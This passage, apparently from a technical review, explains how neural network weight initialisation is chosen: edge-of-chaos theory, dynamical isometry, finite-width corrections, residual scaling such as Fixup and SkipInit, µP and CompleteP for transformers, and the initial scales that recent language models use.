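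Adjusting the scale to training images makes the initial distribution depend on the data, even if the labels are not used. Anyone who plans to use that distribution as a prior in a bound should therefore run the test on separate data, or on synthetic inputs whose length and correlation are fixed in advance.

### Two recursions

For a very wide network, one can calculate the forward measurements without sampling any weights. Let the weights into a layer have variance σ_w²/n, where n is the fan-in, and let the biases have variance σ_b². In this notation, LeCun's rule is σ_w² = 1, He's is σ_w² = 2, and PyTorch's default weights have σ_w² = 1/3.

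Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, start from the size of one signal. If the pre-activations in one layer are Gaussian with mean square q, then those in the next layer have mean square

q′ = σ_w²·E[φ(√q·z)²] + σ_b²,

where φ is the activation function and z is a standard Gaussian. This is the one-layer calculation behind LeCun's and He's rules, with the biases put back. The new step is to treat the average over a layer's units as a fixed number. The units of a deep layer all depend on the same units below them, so they are not independent. Hanin shows that their dependence nevertheless becomes weak enough in wide layers for such averages to settle at their expected values, for a broad class of activation functions and weight distributions.

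For two inputs whose signals have the same mean square q and correlation c, the same reasoning gives

c′ = (σ_w²·E[φ(u₁)φ(u₂)] + σ_b²)/q′,

where u₁ and u₂ are Gaussians with variance q and correlation c. Two identical inputs stay identical, so c = 1 always maps to itself.

With tanh and a non-zero bias variance, the mean square q settles at a steady value q\* whatever the input. In Poole and colleagues' simulations, this often happened within four layers, while correlations between the signals from different inputs took about twenty layers to settle. A steady mean square is therefore little evidence about whether a tanh network still distinguishes its inputs.

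### Order, chaos and the depth scale

What happens to two nearly equal inputs? Suppose their pre-activations at some unit differ by a small δ. After the activation function they differ by about φ′(y)·δ, where φ′(y) is the slope at that unit. The next layer's weights then multiply the mean square of these differences by σ_w². So each layer multiplies the squared distance between the two signals by

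χ = σ_w²·E[φ′(√q\*·z)²].

If χ is below 1, nearby inputs converge as they pass through the network, and Poole and colleagues call the network ordered. If χ is above 1, nearby inputs separate, and the network is chaotic. The settings with χ = 1 form the edge of chaos.

In the backward pass, a gradient passes through the same slopes and weights as the signal did, so in layers of equal width its mean square also changes by a factor of χ per layer. Gradients therefore vanish in ordered networks and explode in chaotic ones. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) derived this result in *Deep Information Propagation* using the extra approximation that the backward pass uses freshly drawn weights. They tested it in networks of 240 layers with 300 units each, and the measured rates agreed well with the predicted ones except close to the edge between order and chaos, where the finite width affected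 the results.

In the ordered phase the gap 1 − c shrinks like χ^l over l layers, or e^(−l/ξ) with

ξ = −1/ln χ.

The depth scale ξ is the number of layers over which the gap falls to 37% of its value. In the chaotic phase, correlations settle below 1, and a similar formula gives the depth scale for their approach to that limit. At the edge of chaos, ξ is infinite.

For tanh with a bias variance of 0.05, solving the equations numerically at σ_w² = 1.3 gives q\* ≈ 0.32 and χ ≈ 0.88, so the depth scale is about 8 layers. At the same bias variance, the edge is at σ_w² ≈ 1.76, where q\* ≈ 0.57. With zero biases, LeCun's σ_w² = 1 is exactly on the edge for tanh, at the endpoint where q\* = 0 and q falls like 1/(2l). He's ReLU rule, σ_w² = 2 with zero biases, is a moderate mistake for a tanh network because it makes the network chaotic, with χ ≈ 1.11, and the gradient's mean square would grow about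 150-fold over 50 layers.

To test whether the depth scale ξ limits training, Schoenholz and colleagues trained tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with σ_w² between 1 and 4 and σ_b² = 0.05. Networks trained when their depth was below about 6ξ and failed beyond it. This held for both data sets, two optimisers and different training times. For σ_w² = 1.3, the limit is about 47 layers. The factor of 6 is empirical, and they could not explain it. After six depth scales, about 0.25% of the gap between two inputs remains, which gradient descent can apparently still use.

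Dropout removes the edge. It applies different random masks to two copies of the same input, so their outputs differ and c = 1 no longer maps to itself. Dropping only 1% of the units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers. The test should therefore include dropout if training will use it.

### ReLU's single critical point

For ReLU the slope is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so χ = σ_w²/2 at any signal size, and χ = 1 requires σ_w² = 2. The mean square follows q′ = (σ_w²/2)·q + σ_b², which grows without limit at σ_w² = 2 unless the biases are zero. The edge of chaos is therefore a single point, which is He's rule with zero biases. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*, call it a weak edge of chaos, because q keeps its initial value there instead of converging to a single value. Kaiming He and colleagues had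 derived the rule from signal sizes, without considering correlations.

PyTorch's default weights are far inside the ordered phase, with χ = 1/6 and a depth scale of about half a layer.

At He's point, correlations still creep towards 1. The correlation map for ReLU has a closed form:

c′ = [√(1 − c²) + c·(π − arccos c)]/π.

Two inputs with correlation 0 have correlation 0.32 after one ReLU layer, 0.87 after ten and about 0.99 after fifty. To see the rate, write c = 1 − ε and expand for small ε, which gives

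ε′ ≈ ε − (2√2/3π)·ε^(3/2).

The first term has coefficient 1, because χ = 1, so ε does not decay exponentially. The second term makes ε fall like 9π²/(2l²), the rate that Hayou and colleagues prove. For smooth activation functions such as tanh on their own edge, the leading correction is proportional to ε², so ε falls more slowly, like 1/l.

A correlation c of 0.99 deep in a ReLU network with He weights can occur even when the initialisation is correct. Plotting the gap 1 − c on a logarithmic scale against depth distinguishes this case from a mistake. A straight line means the variance is wrong, while a critical network should give a curve that flattens out.

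### Why a correct average is not enough

χ describes an average over directions. A network's input-output Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks small input changes along a set of perpendicular directions. When layers have equal width, χ = 1 makes the average squared singular value 1, but the individual values can still be very unequal.

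The singular values of a deep network's Jacobian can be very unequal, even in a linear network, which has no activation function and whose Jacobian is the product of its weight matrices. For a product of 50 large n × n Gaussian matrices whose entries have variance 1/n, the largest squared singular value is about 137. Since the average is still 1, most of the others must be close to zero. Gradient descent then learns quickly along a few directions and hardly at all along the rest.

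*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) introduced a stronger requirement, called dynamical isometry, that all the singular values be close to 1. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so orthogonal weights meet this requirement exactly in a linear network of any depth. The number of passes through the data needed for learning then does not depend on depth. Scaled Gaussian weights fail the requirement, and the number of passes grows with depth.

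With an activation function, the Jacobian is a product of weight matrices alternating with diagonal matrices of the activation's slopes. If a tanh network has orthogonal weights and its steady signal is small, nearly all the slopes are close to 1 and the product stays almost orthogonal. If the signal is large, many units are on the flat ends of the tanh curve, and the Jacobian no longer preserves lengths. With ReLU, each layer zeroes about half of the directions and has to stretch the others to keep the average scale unchanged, which orthogonal weights cannot correct.

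This explains the mixed results that *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (2017) notes from early experiments that switched from Gaussian to orthogonal weights in nonlinear networks. According to the survey *Optimization for deep learning* (2019), later analysis of infinitely wide networks found that S-shaped activation functions with orthogonal weights can reach dynamical isometry, and that Gaussian weights cannot.

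Burkholz and Dubatovka avoided the problem for ReLU by sharing weights. Each unit has a partner with the opposite weights, and the next layer subtracts the partner's output from the unit's. Since ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) = y, the pair passes y on unchanged. The scheme consistently beat He's rule in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, it makes the network exactly linear at initialisation, which is a drastic choice if the initial distribution is to serve as a prior. Near-isometric tanh networks are also biased towards linear functions, but less strongly.

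For convolutions, the whole operation has to preserve length, not just the weight matrix at each filter position. The simplest such filter has an orthogonal matrix across channels at its centre and zeros elsewhere, so it applies the same rotation at every pixel. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, gave an algorithm for drawing random orthogonal kernels and used them to train plain convolutional networks of 10,000 layers, without skip connections or batch normalisation. This is strong evidence that suitable initialisation can remove depth as an obstacle to training, though it doesn't show that plain networks this deep are worth using.

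### What finite width does to He's rule

Averages over a layer of n units fluctuate, and the fluctuations multiply across the layers of a deep network. The analysis so far has treated these averages as fixed.

Consider a ReLU layer with n inputs, n outputs, zero biases and Gaussian He weights. Given an input vector x, each pre-activation is an independent Gaussian with variance 2|x|²/n. The ratio of the output's squared length to the input's is therefore

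r = (2/n)·(ReLU(z₁)² + … + ReLU(zₙ)²),

with independent standard Gaussians z₁ to zₙ. The mean of ReLU(z)² is 1/2, so r has mean 1, as He's rule intends. The mean of ReLU(z)⁴ is 3/2, half of the Gaussian's fourth moment of 3. The variance of ReLU(z)² is then 3/2 − 1/4 = 5/4, and the variance of r is (4/n²)·n·(5/4) = 5/n.

After L layers the squared length is a product of L such ratios, so its logarithm is a sum. For r close to 1, the average of ln r is roughly minus half the variance of r, or −5/(2n), so the logarithm tends to fall with depth even though each ratio averages 1. With β = 5L/n, the sum has mean about −β/2 and variance about β. In *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, Hanin and Nica (2018) prove that the sum is also approximately Gaussian when depth and width grow together. The result holds for gradients as well as signals, and it barely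 depends on the shape of the weights' distribution.

For 50 layers of width 50, β is 5. The typical squared length falls to e^(−2.5), about 8% of its starting value, while the mean stays at the starting value. Under the Gaussian approximation, only 13% of draws end above the mean, and the middle 95% range from a thousandth of the starting value to 6.6 times it. An average over many draws would show no change, so the test has to examine each draw separately.

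Theories that take the width to infinity before the depth predict no fluctuation, however deep the network. The useful quantity is the ratio of depth to width or, when layers differ in width, the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths. In *How to Start Training*, Hanin and Rolnick (2018) tested this sum on MNIST by counting the passes through the data that a network needed to reach 20% accuracy. Networks with layers of 30 and 10 units, in any of three arrangements, started to learn about as fast as networks with a constant width of 15, which have the same sum. Networks with a constant width of 20 were faster at every depth, although they had as many units as the mixed ones. Reaching such a low accuracy shows that training has started but doesn't indicate how well the network will eventually perform.

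### Correcting the scale in narrow networks

If the typical length of the signal shrinks with depth, raising the variance of the weights can prevent this. *Optimal Initialization in Depth* calculates the variance needed for leaky ReLU networks without biases. It proves a law of large numbers, which states that (1/L)·ln|x_L| tends to a constant called the Lyapunov exponent as the depth L grows at fixed width, where |x_L| is the length of the signal at layer L. By a central limit theorem, the fluctuations of ln|x_L| around this trend are roughly Gaussian, with a standard deviation that grows like √L. The signal vanishes if the exponent is negative and explodes if it is positive, so Lyapunov initialisation sets the standard deviation of the weights to make the exponent zero.

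The table below gives the exponents under He's rule for a leaky slope of 0.1. The fourth column gives the typical length (not squared) after 50 layers, as a fraction of the input's length.

| Width | He standard deviation | Exponent per layer | Length after 50 layers | Corrected standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.995 | −0.822 | about 10⁻¹⁸ | 2.263 |
| 8 | 0.497 | −0.188 | 0.00008 | 0.600 |
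| 64 | 0.176 | −0.020 | 0.37 | 0.179 |
| 1,024 | 0.044 | −0.001 | 0.94 | 0.044 |

The correction more than doubles the standard deviation at width 2, adds 2% at width 64, and makes almost no difference at width 1,024. The law of large numbers fails for plain ReLU because all the units in a layer can output zero at once. At width 2 this happens in one layer out of four, and rescaling cannot restore a zero signal.

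The typical size and the mean squared length cannot both stay constant with depth. In the example with 50 ReLU layers of width 50, keeping the typical size constant takes about 5% more weight variance per layer, which makes the mean squared length grow twelvefold. The typical size is what matters to someone training a single network.

The correction helped a great deal in experiments on very deep, narrow networks. On MNIST, with 100 layers of 10 units and a slope of 0.1, the Lyapunov versions clearly beat Glorot's rule, He's rule and scaled orthogonal weights over 100 seeds. Each network either failed to train or scored above 85%, so the gain came from more networks training successfully. Another experiment trained networks with 60 layers of two units to learn the polynomial x⁵ + x² − x. After 10,000 steps, the median loss over the best 80 of 100 seeds was 3.18 with He's rule, which is about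 what a network would get by outputting zero everywhere. The median was 0.63 with corrected Gaussian weights and 0.35 with corrected orthogonal weights.

A refinement draws a number of candidate networks proportional to √L and keeps the one whose average output length is closest to 1. This lowered the polynomial losses further, to 0.22 and 0.10, but on MNIST it helped only in early training. Selecting among candidates also changes the distribution of initial networks.

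### The edge of chaos in a narrow network

The distance between two inputs fluctuates in the same way as the length of one. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, treats its logarithm as a random walk whose average step is

ln χ + a/n,

where a is a negative number that depends on the activation function and the steady signal. On the infinite-width edge ln χ is zero, so in a typical finite network nearby inputs still converge. To stop them one has to raise σ_w², for tanh with σ_b² = 0.05 by about 8/n. At width 64 the formula gives a shift of 0.12, and simulations give 0.14. For orthogonal weights, which add no length fluctuations of their own, the measured shift was about four times smaller.

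Earlier calculations had found no shift of order 1/n in the edge, while simulations had found one. Caesar attributes the disagreement to the difference between the average over networks and the typical network. The calculations used averages over draws, which are dominated by a few networks with growing distances, and the weight variance that preserves the average distance is slightly below the infinite-width edge. The simulations followed single networks. Gradients follow the same walk as distances. In a tanh network of width 64 on the infinite-width edge, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output is 8% of its value at the output, compared with 83% on the shifted edge.

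The remaining choice is a point along the edge. A larger steady signal makes a tanh network more nonlinear, but it also makes different inputs converge faster. Caesar measured how much of the similarity between inputs was still recoverable at the output, and recommends the largest steady signal that does not reduce this amount, which is q\* = 0.31 for 32 layers and 0.14 for 96. The resulting rule, Crinit, combines this choice with the shifted edge and a first layer that produces the steady signal immediately. When the shifted edge has no point with a signal that small, as with 96 layers of width 64, Crinit uses the zero-bias end of the edge.

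Caesar trained a hundred tanh networks of width 64 per rule on MNIST for two epochs. The mean test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Initial weights | 32 layers | 96 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, LeCun's variance | 94.4 | 71.3 |
| Gaussian, infinite-width edge at Crinit's signal size | 95.1 | 89.3 |
| Gaussian, Crinit | 95.2 | 90.3 |
| Orthogonal, σ_w² = 1 | 95.4 | 94.3 |
| Orthogonal, infinite-width edge at Crinit's signal size | 95.8 | 95.5 |
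| Orthogonal, Crinit | 95.8 | 95.5 |

The finite-width correction alone made no measurable difference to accuracy. At 96 layers with Gaussian weights, it gained 0.9 points, with a standard error of 1.2. Most of the improvement over LeCun's rule came from the choice of signal size and the first layer. Changing from Gaussian to orthogonal weights at LeCun's variance gained 23 points, more than any change of variance among the Gaussian rules. Networks with PyTorch's default variance stayed at 11.35% accuracy at both depths, the score for labelling every test image a 1.

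Correcting the typical length did not clearly help ReLU networks with 96 layers of width 64. They reached 49.1% with He's rule and 48.0% when its variance was raised to preserve the typical length, a difference within the error. Networks using a leaky ReLU, with its slope set by Crinit to keep inputs apart, reached 92.5%, averaged over the 79 out of 100 that did not diverge. Vanishing length seems to be the main obstacle at width 2 or 10, where the length shrinks by many orders of magnitude. At width 64, the bigger problem is probably that different inputs converge. Caesar's networks had no skip connections or normalisation layers, which deep ReLU networks rely on in practice.

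## Adapting the variance to residual networks, transformers and growing width

Most deep networks now in use are residual networks. They consist of blocks, each of which computes

x′ = x + F(x),

where the branch F is a short stack of ordinary layers, and a skip connection carries x past them unchanged. The rules for plain layers make F(x) as large as x. That is too large here, because the block then adds the two together.

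### Why He's rule fails with skip connections

If the last layer of the branch has independent zero-mean weights, the cross terms between x and F(x) average to zero, as they did within a single layer, so the mean square of x′ is the sum of the mean squares of x and F(x). He's rule makes these two equal, so each block doubles the mean square, and 50 blocks multiply it by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The gradients explode too. Zhang, Dauphin and Ma (2019), in *Fixup Initialization*, prove that in a ReLU classifier without normalisation and with all biases at zero, the gradient reaching a block is at least (loss − ln c)/|x|, where c is the number of classes and |x| is the size of the block's input. This bound is very large in the early blocks, because |x| is still moderate there while outputs tens of millions of times too large make the loss enormous.

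Suppose the output of each branch has only s times the mean square of its input. Over L blocks, the mean square then grows by a factor of (1 + s)^L. With s = 0.1, this factor is 117 for 50 blocks. With s = 1/L, it is 2.69 for 50 blocks and never exceeds e ≈ 2.72 at any depth. For a branch with one ReLU layer, setting s = 1/L means using a weight variance of 2/(L·n) instead of 2/n. The mean squared distance between nearby inputs grows by the same factor, so a network with this scaling stays near the edge of chaos however deep it is.

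One could also keep full-size branches and divide the output of every block by √2, which holds the mean square exactly constant. De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, tried both remedies on CIFAR-10. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Version | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 93.5 | 94.7 | 94.6 |
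| No normalisation, full-size branches | 93.0 | failed | failed |
| No normalisation, blocks divided by √2 | 92.4 | 88.9 | failed |
| No normalisation, branches times 1/√L | 93.0 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| No normalisation, branches times 0 | 93.3 | 94.2 | 94.3 |

Dividing by √2 fails because it shrinks the skip path along with the branch. Each block halves the share of the signal that came through skip connections alone, so after 50 blocks that share is about 10⁻¹⁵. De and Smith chose the learning rates on the test set, which makes all the results look slightly better than they should but cannot explain the failures.

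### Fixup and branches that start at zero

In the last two rows, the factor on each branch is a trainable number, a scheme that De and Smith call SkipInit. A network can learn when this factor starts at zero, unlike one whose weights are all zero, because the other weights in each branch are random. The factor's gradient is the product of the signal from the random layers before it and the gradient arriving over the skip connections, both of which are nonzero. After the first step the factor is no longer zero, so the rest of the branch starts to learn, and its random initial weights keep the units distinct.

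Fixup does the same with weights, and it also controls the size of the first training step. Zhang and colleagues wanted one step of SGD to change the network's output by an amount independent of depth. The L branches change the output in highly correlated directions, so their changes add up to about L times one change, and each branch should contribute only 1/L of the total.

To turn this into a rule for the weights, they replace a branch of m layers with a product of m positive numbers, F(x) = a₁a₂…a_m·x. The gradient for one factor is proportional to the product of x and all the other factors. A step in that factor therefore changes F by the learning rate times the square of this product. The square is largest for the smallest factor, and it has to be about 1/L, so the other factors must multiply to about 1/√L. Fixup sets the last factor to zero and scales each of the remaining m − 1 by

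L^(−1/(2m−2)).

With 50 branches of two layers each, the first layer of each branch gets He weights multiplied by 0.14 and the second layer gets zeros. With three layers per branch, the first two get He weights multiplied by 0.38.

Fixup also sets the final classification layer to zero and adds a few trainable multipliers and biases. Zhang and colleagues found that the rescaling was necessary and sufficient for training extremely deep networks, while the other parts improved the results. With 10,000 layers, Fixup matched batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 after one pass through the data. They stopped there to save computation, so this result covers only the start of training.

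Setting weights to exactly zero causes two problems if the initial distribution is to serve as a prior. With a zero classification layer, every draw from the prior gives the same constant function. In a PAC-Bayes bound, the KL divergence is infinite if the prior fixes a weight at zero and the posterior spreads it out. Multiplying the residual branches by 1/√L instead avoids both problems and, in De and Smith's experiments, trains about as well.

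### What normalisation takes over from the variance

Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values to mean zero and variance one across the current batch. Layer normalisation does this across the units of a layer, separately for each input, and RMSNorm, a common variant, only divides by the root mean square. All three normally then multiply each unit by a trainable gain that starts at one.

If a branch begins by normalising its input, its output has the same size however large x is. With He weights, each block then adds about 1 to the mean square, so after 50 blocks it is about 51 instead of 10¹⁵. The branch in block ℓ supplies only a fraction 1/(ℓ + 1) of the mean square of the block's output, so normalisation shrinks deep branches relative to the skip path, much as the factor 1/√L does. De and Smith argue that this is the main reason why batch normalisation makes deep residual networks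 trainable. As evidence, they report that networks fail at large depths if the branch is not shrunk in this way, for example when normalisation is placed on the skip path.

The initial variance still affects how fast a normalised network learns. If a layer feeds straight into a normalisation layer, doubling its weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient. Relative to the weights, an SGD step is then a quarter as large, while an Adam step is half as large because Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size.

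Normalisation also divides small changes in the signal by the signal's size. If a signal has a root mean square of 0.02, a normalisation layer magnifies small changes in it about 50 times, and magnifies the gradients by the same factor on the way back. The size of the first signal in the network therefore still needs a deliberate choice.

Batch normalisation has another drawback for studying priors. The output for one image depends on the other images in the batch, so a draw of the weights does not define a function of a single input until the batch statistics are fixed. Layer normalisation does not have this problem.

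### Transformers and the standard deviation of 0.02

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector of d numbers, its embedding, where d is the model's width. Each block then adds the outputs of two branches to the vector. The attention branch brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward branch is a small fully connected network. The running sum is called the residual stream.

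GPT-2, introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), applies layer normalisation at the start of each branch and scales the initial weights of the residual layers by 1/√N, where N is the number of such layers. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) reproduces the smallest GPT-2 with a general standard deviation of 0.02. The model's 12 blocks have 24 branches, so the matrices that write into the residual stream use 0.02/√24, or about 0.0041. Normalisation already limits growth to a fixed amount per branch, and this extra factor stops the total from growing with depth.

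The value 0.02 does not depend on the width. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) calls it consistent with Glorot's rule. At GPT-2's width of 768, Glorot's rule gives a close value of 0.023 for the feed-forward layer from 768 to 3,072 units, but 0.036 for a layer from 768 to 768.

With the variance fixed at 0.0004, the product of fan-in and variance grows in proportion to width. It is about 0.31 at width 768 and 4.9 at width 12,288, the width of the largest GPT-3 model. The fixed variance agrees with LeCun's rule only at width 2,500 and with He's only at 5,000.

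In a transformer, normalisation keeps this difference from compounding over the layers, but the difference still affects each attention branch. Each position has a query and a key, both vectors of k numbers. The score for a pair of positions is the inner product of a query and a key, divided by √k, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. If the input has mean square 1 and fan-in times variance is s, each entry of a query or key has variance s. The inner product then has standard deviation s·√k, and the score has standard deviation s. A position whose score is one standard deviation above average gets 1.4 times the weight of an average one at width 768, and about 136 times at width 12,288. At initialisation, the narrow model therefore averages over the text almost evenly, while the wide one puts most of its weight on a few random positions. Some recent models also normalise queries and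 keys, which removes this effect.

### Maximal update parametrisation

Scaling the variance as 1/fan-in would give the attention scores the same spread at every width. It would not be enough to make wide and narrow networks train alike, because the first gradient step upsets the balance. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, show this with a linear network that has one input, one output and n hidden units:

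f(x) = (v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ)·x.

Under the standard rule the input weights u have variance 1 and the output weights v have variance 1/n, so f starts at about the size of x. One step of SGD changes each vᵢ to vᵢ + θuᵢ and each uᵢ to uᵢ + θvᵢ, where θ depends on the error and the learning rate but not on the width. Multiplying out, the output changes by approximately

θ·(Σuᵢ² + Σvᵢ²)·x ≈ θ·(n + 1)·x.

With θ = 0.1, a network of 100 units changes its output by about 10x, and one of 10,000 units by about 1,000x. Dividing the learning rate by n would fix this, but the contribution from changing the input weights, which was fine before, would shrink to θ/n, so these weights would hardly learn in a wide network.

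Maximal update parametrisation, or µP, gives each kind of weight its own variance and learning rate. In the toy network, v gets variance 1/n² and a learning rate divided by n, and u gets a learning rate multiplied by n. The change is then θ·(Σuᵢ²/n + n·Σvᵢ²)·x ≈ 2θx at any width, and each layer contributes about half.

The general reason is that learned terms add up faster than random ones. A sum of n random products grows like √n because the terms partly cancel. A gradient step adds to each weight an amount aligned with its input, so the resulting products tend to have the same sign and their sum grows like n. Adam moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, so in a hidden layer its learning rate has to fall like 1/n. Training also moves the hidden units in the direction of the output weights. If the output weights had size 1/√n, the n aligned products would add up to √n, so the weights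 need size 1/n and variance 1/n².

| Weights | Initial variance | SGD learning rate | Adam learning rate | With Adam, at 16 times the width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights | 1/fan-in | grows with fan-out | constant | no change |
| Hidden weights | 1/fan-in | constant | falls as 1/fan-in | standard deviation ÷ 4, learning rate ÷ 16 |
| Output weights | 1/fan-in² | falls as 1/fan-in | falls as 1/fan-in | standard deviation ÷ 16, learning rate ÷ 16 |

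Biases follow the same learning-rate rule as the input weights. In a transformer, µP also divides the attention scores by k instead of √k, because training makes queries and keys correlated.

Because these rules only cover changes in width, one first tunes a small model in the ordinary way, then applies the last column, or its equivalent, to the large one. If a standard deviation of 0.02 works for the hidden weights at width 768, it should be 0.005 at width 12,288.

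In the experiments, settings transferred well across widths under µP. For a ReLU network on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate under the standard rule shifted about tenfold between widths 256 and 8,192, while under µP the best rate at width 128 was still best at 8,192. For the language model BERT-large, with 350 million parameters, settings tuned on a 13-million-parameter model and transferred with µP gave a test loss of 1.683, against 1.731 for a well-tuned published recipe. Training diverged when the small model's settings were copied without µP.

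In the largest test, Yang and colleagues tuned a 40-million-parameter model and transferred the settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. Tuning took 7% as much compute as pretraining, and the validation loss was 1.98, against 2.03 when they retrained the model with its original settings. However, the two models used different position encodings by mistake, and the µP model used higher numerical precision because training had diverged at lower precision. The transferred settings work at this scale, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from them.

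Dropout and weight decay did not transfer, since the right amount of regularisation also depends on the amount of data. The best initial standard deviation transferred across width but poorly across depth. The theory is still incomplete. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Hayou with the first formal proof of transfer across width, which was published in 2026 and covers only linear networks. New architectures can need new rules, as Holtzman, Krotov and Hanin (2026) found in *Hyperparameter Transfer for Dense Associative Memories* for networks that reuse weights in different layers.

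µP also changes the prior over functions. Its initial outputs shrink like 1/√n, so a very wide network starts close to the zero function whatever the draw. A network can therefore have good settings for training and an initial distribution that says almost nothing about which functions are likely.

### Scaling with depth: CompleteP and its successors

A residual network that grows in depth needs a multiplier on its branches:

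x′ = x + L^(−α)·F(x).

With α = 0.5, this is the 1/√L factor from above, which keeps the initial signal stable. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue for α = 1 in *Don't be lazy*. They call the resulting scheme CompleteP and combine it with µP's rules for width.

Their argument is about training, since any α from 0.5 upwards keeps the initial signal stable. The changes in L branches add up, so each should move the residual stream by about 1/L. With Adam, this requires a learning rate proportional to L^(α−1), which falls like 1/√L for α = 0.5 and is constant for α = 1. In a branch with two successive weight matrices, a training step changes the output through terms that contain the update to one matrix and a term that contains the updates to both. The ratio of the term with both updates to those with one is proportional to L^(α−1). With α = 0.5, this ratio is ten times smaller at 100 blocks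 than at one, so each branch behaves more like its linear approximation as depth grows, which is a case of lazy training. With α = 1, the ratio is the same at every depth.

Dey and colleagues trained transformers of 2 to 128 layers and found that the best learning rate and initial standard deviation stayed the same across depths only with α = 1. In models with 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters, CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation than µP to reach the same loss with 32 layers, the best shape they found, and 34.4% less with 179 narrow layers. These estimates rest on a curve fitted to three model sizes, but they clearly show that models much deeper than usual benefit most.

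Later work agrees that α = 1 works but disagrees about α = 0.5. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, found that both values transfer, with α = 0.5 slightly better for their largest model. They note that the public code for CompleteP set one of Adam's constants contrary to CompleteP's own recommendation, which might have hurt the α = 0.5 runs. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, again found that α = 0.5 was often unstable or failed to transfer in GPT-2-style models. Their theory explains why earlier work had favoured α = 0.5. A branch with a single weight matrix can use 1/√L because it has no term in which two matrices change. Branches with two or more matrices, including those in transformers, need 1/L. Since α = 1 has worked in all three sets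 of experiments, it is the safer choice.

Other extensions cover particular components. Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GQA-μP*, reach CompleteP's depth rule without the argument about lazy training and add a rule for attention in which several queries share a key. Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*, study mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks, and transfer settings from 51 million to 2 billion parameters. For mixture-of-experts models with more than 100 billion parameters, *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) scales only the width and keeps the depth fixed, describing transfer across depth as highly unstable.

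Multiplying the residual branch by a constant and using smaller initial weights can give exactly the same initial functions. However, the multiplier also shrinks the effect of every later update, whereas GPT-2's factor scales only the starting values. Two networks can therefore have the same prior over functions but need different learning rates.

### What current language models use

Several recent reports state their initial distribution. The third column gives fan-in times variance for a layer that reads the residual stream.

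| Model or source | Standard deviation | Fan-in × variance | Treatment of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 reproduction (2026) | 0.02 at width 768 | 0.31 | output matrices ÷ √(2L) |
| DeepSeek-V3, as Arcee reports it | 0.006 at width 7,168 | 0.26 | not stated |
| Arcee Trinity Large (2026) | 0.5/√d | 0.25 | gain of 1/√L after each branch |
| Loopie (2026) | √(2/(5d)), embeddings 1/√d | 0.40 | not stated |
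| ArchSpace baselines (2026) | √(2/(5d)) | 0.40 | output matrices ÷ √L |

In the newer models, the standard deviation falls with width, and fan-in times variance is close to the value given by a standard deviation of 0.02 at GPT-2's original width. The formula √(2/(5d)) is Glorot's rule for a feed-forward layer from d to 4d units, applied to every layer. The formula uses the model width d instead of each layer's fan-in, so for the second feed-forward layer, whose fan-in is 4d, fan-in times variance is four times the value in the table. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and *ArchSpace* (2026) use Gaussians cut off at three standard deviations, which reduces the variance by less than 3%.

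Trinity Large and the Loopie models start the embeddings on a larger scale than the weights inside the blocks. Trinity Large multiplies the embeddings by √d, which gives entries with standard deviation 0.5. The Loopie models give them a standard deviation of 1/√d, about 1.6 times that of the block weights. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) explains that the embeddings set the scale of the skip path, while the branches should respond only weakly to changes in their input. Normalisation layers magnify embeddings of size 0.02 about 50-fold and embeddings of size 0.5 twofold, which fits this explanation.

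Trinity Large also normalises the output of each branch and multiplies it by a gain that starts at 1/√L. Each branch then adds 1/L to the mean square of the residual stream, whatever the variance of its weights. Because these non-random gains set the residual scaling, a description of this model's prior has to include them.

Depth scaling does not always help. *SIGMA* (2025) compared the default initialisation in the training library Megatron, which shrinks the output matrices with depth, with a single standard deviation for all weights. The single value gave a smoother loss and fewer gradient spikes. This was only one pair of runs, but a normalised transformer plausibly does not need the factor, since its signal grows only linearly with depth.

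According to *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), the Hugging Face model library uses the old standard deviation of 0.02 by default for the architectures the paper studies, including Qwen 3.5. A user who creates such a model with fresh weights gets this value, but the developers may have trained with a different one. Many developers do not report the value they used. The training set-up in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, lists widths, optimisers and learning rates for two models but no initial standard deviation.

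### Which rule for which network

L is the number of blocks and d is the model width. The table's values for transformers are based more on recent practice than on controlled comparisons.

| Architecture | Initial weights | Extra scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU network | He, zero biases | none, unless the network is narrow for its depth |
| Residual network without normalisation | He | branches times 1/√L, or Fixup |
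| Residual network with normalised branches | He | none needed; keep normalisation off the skip path |
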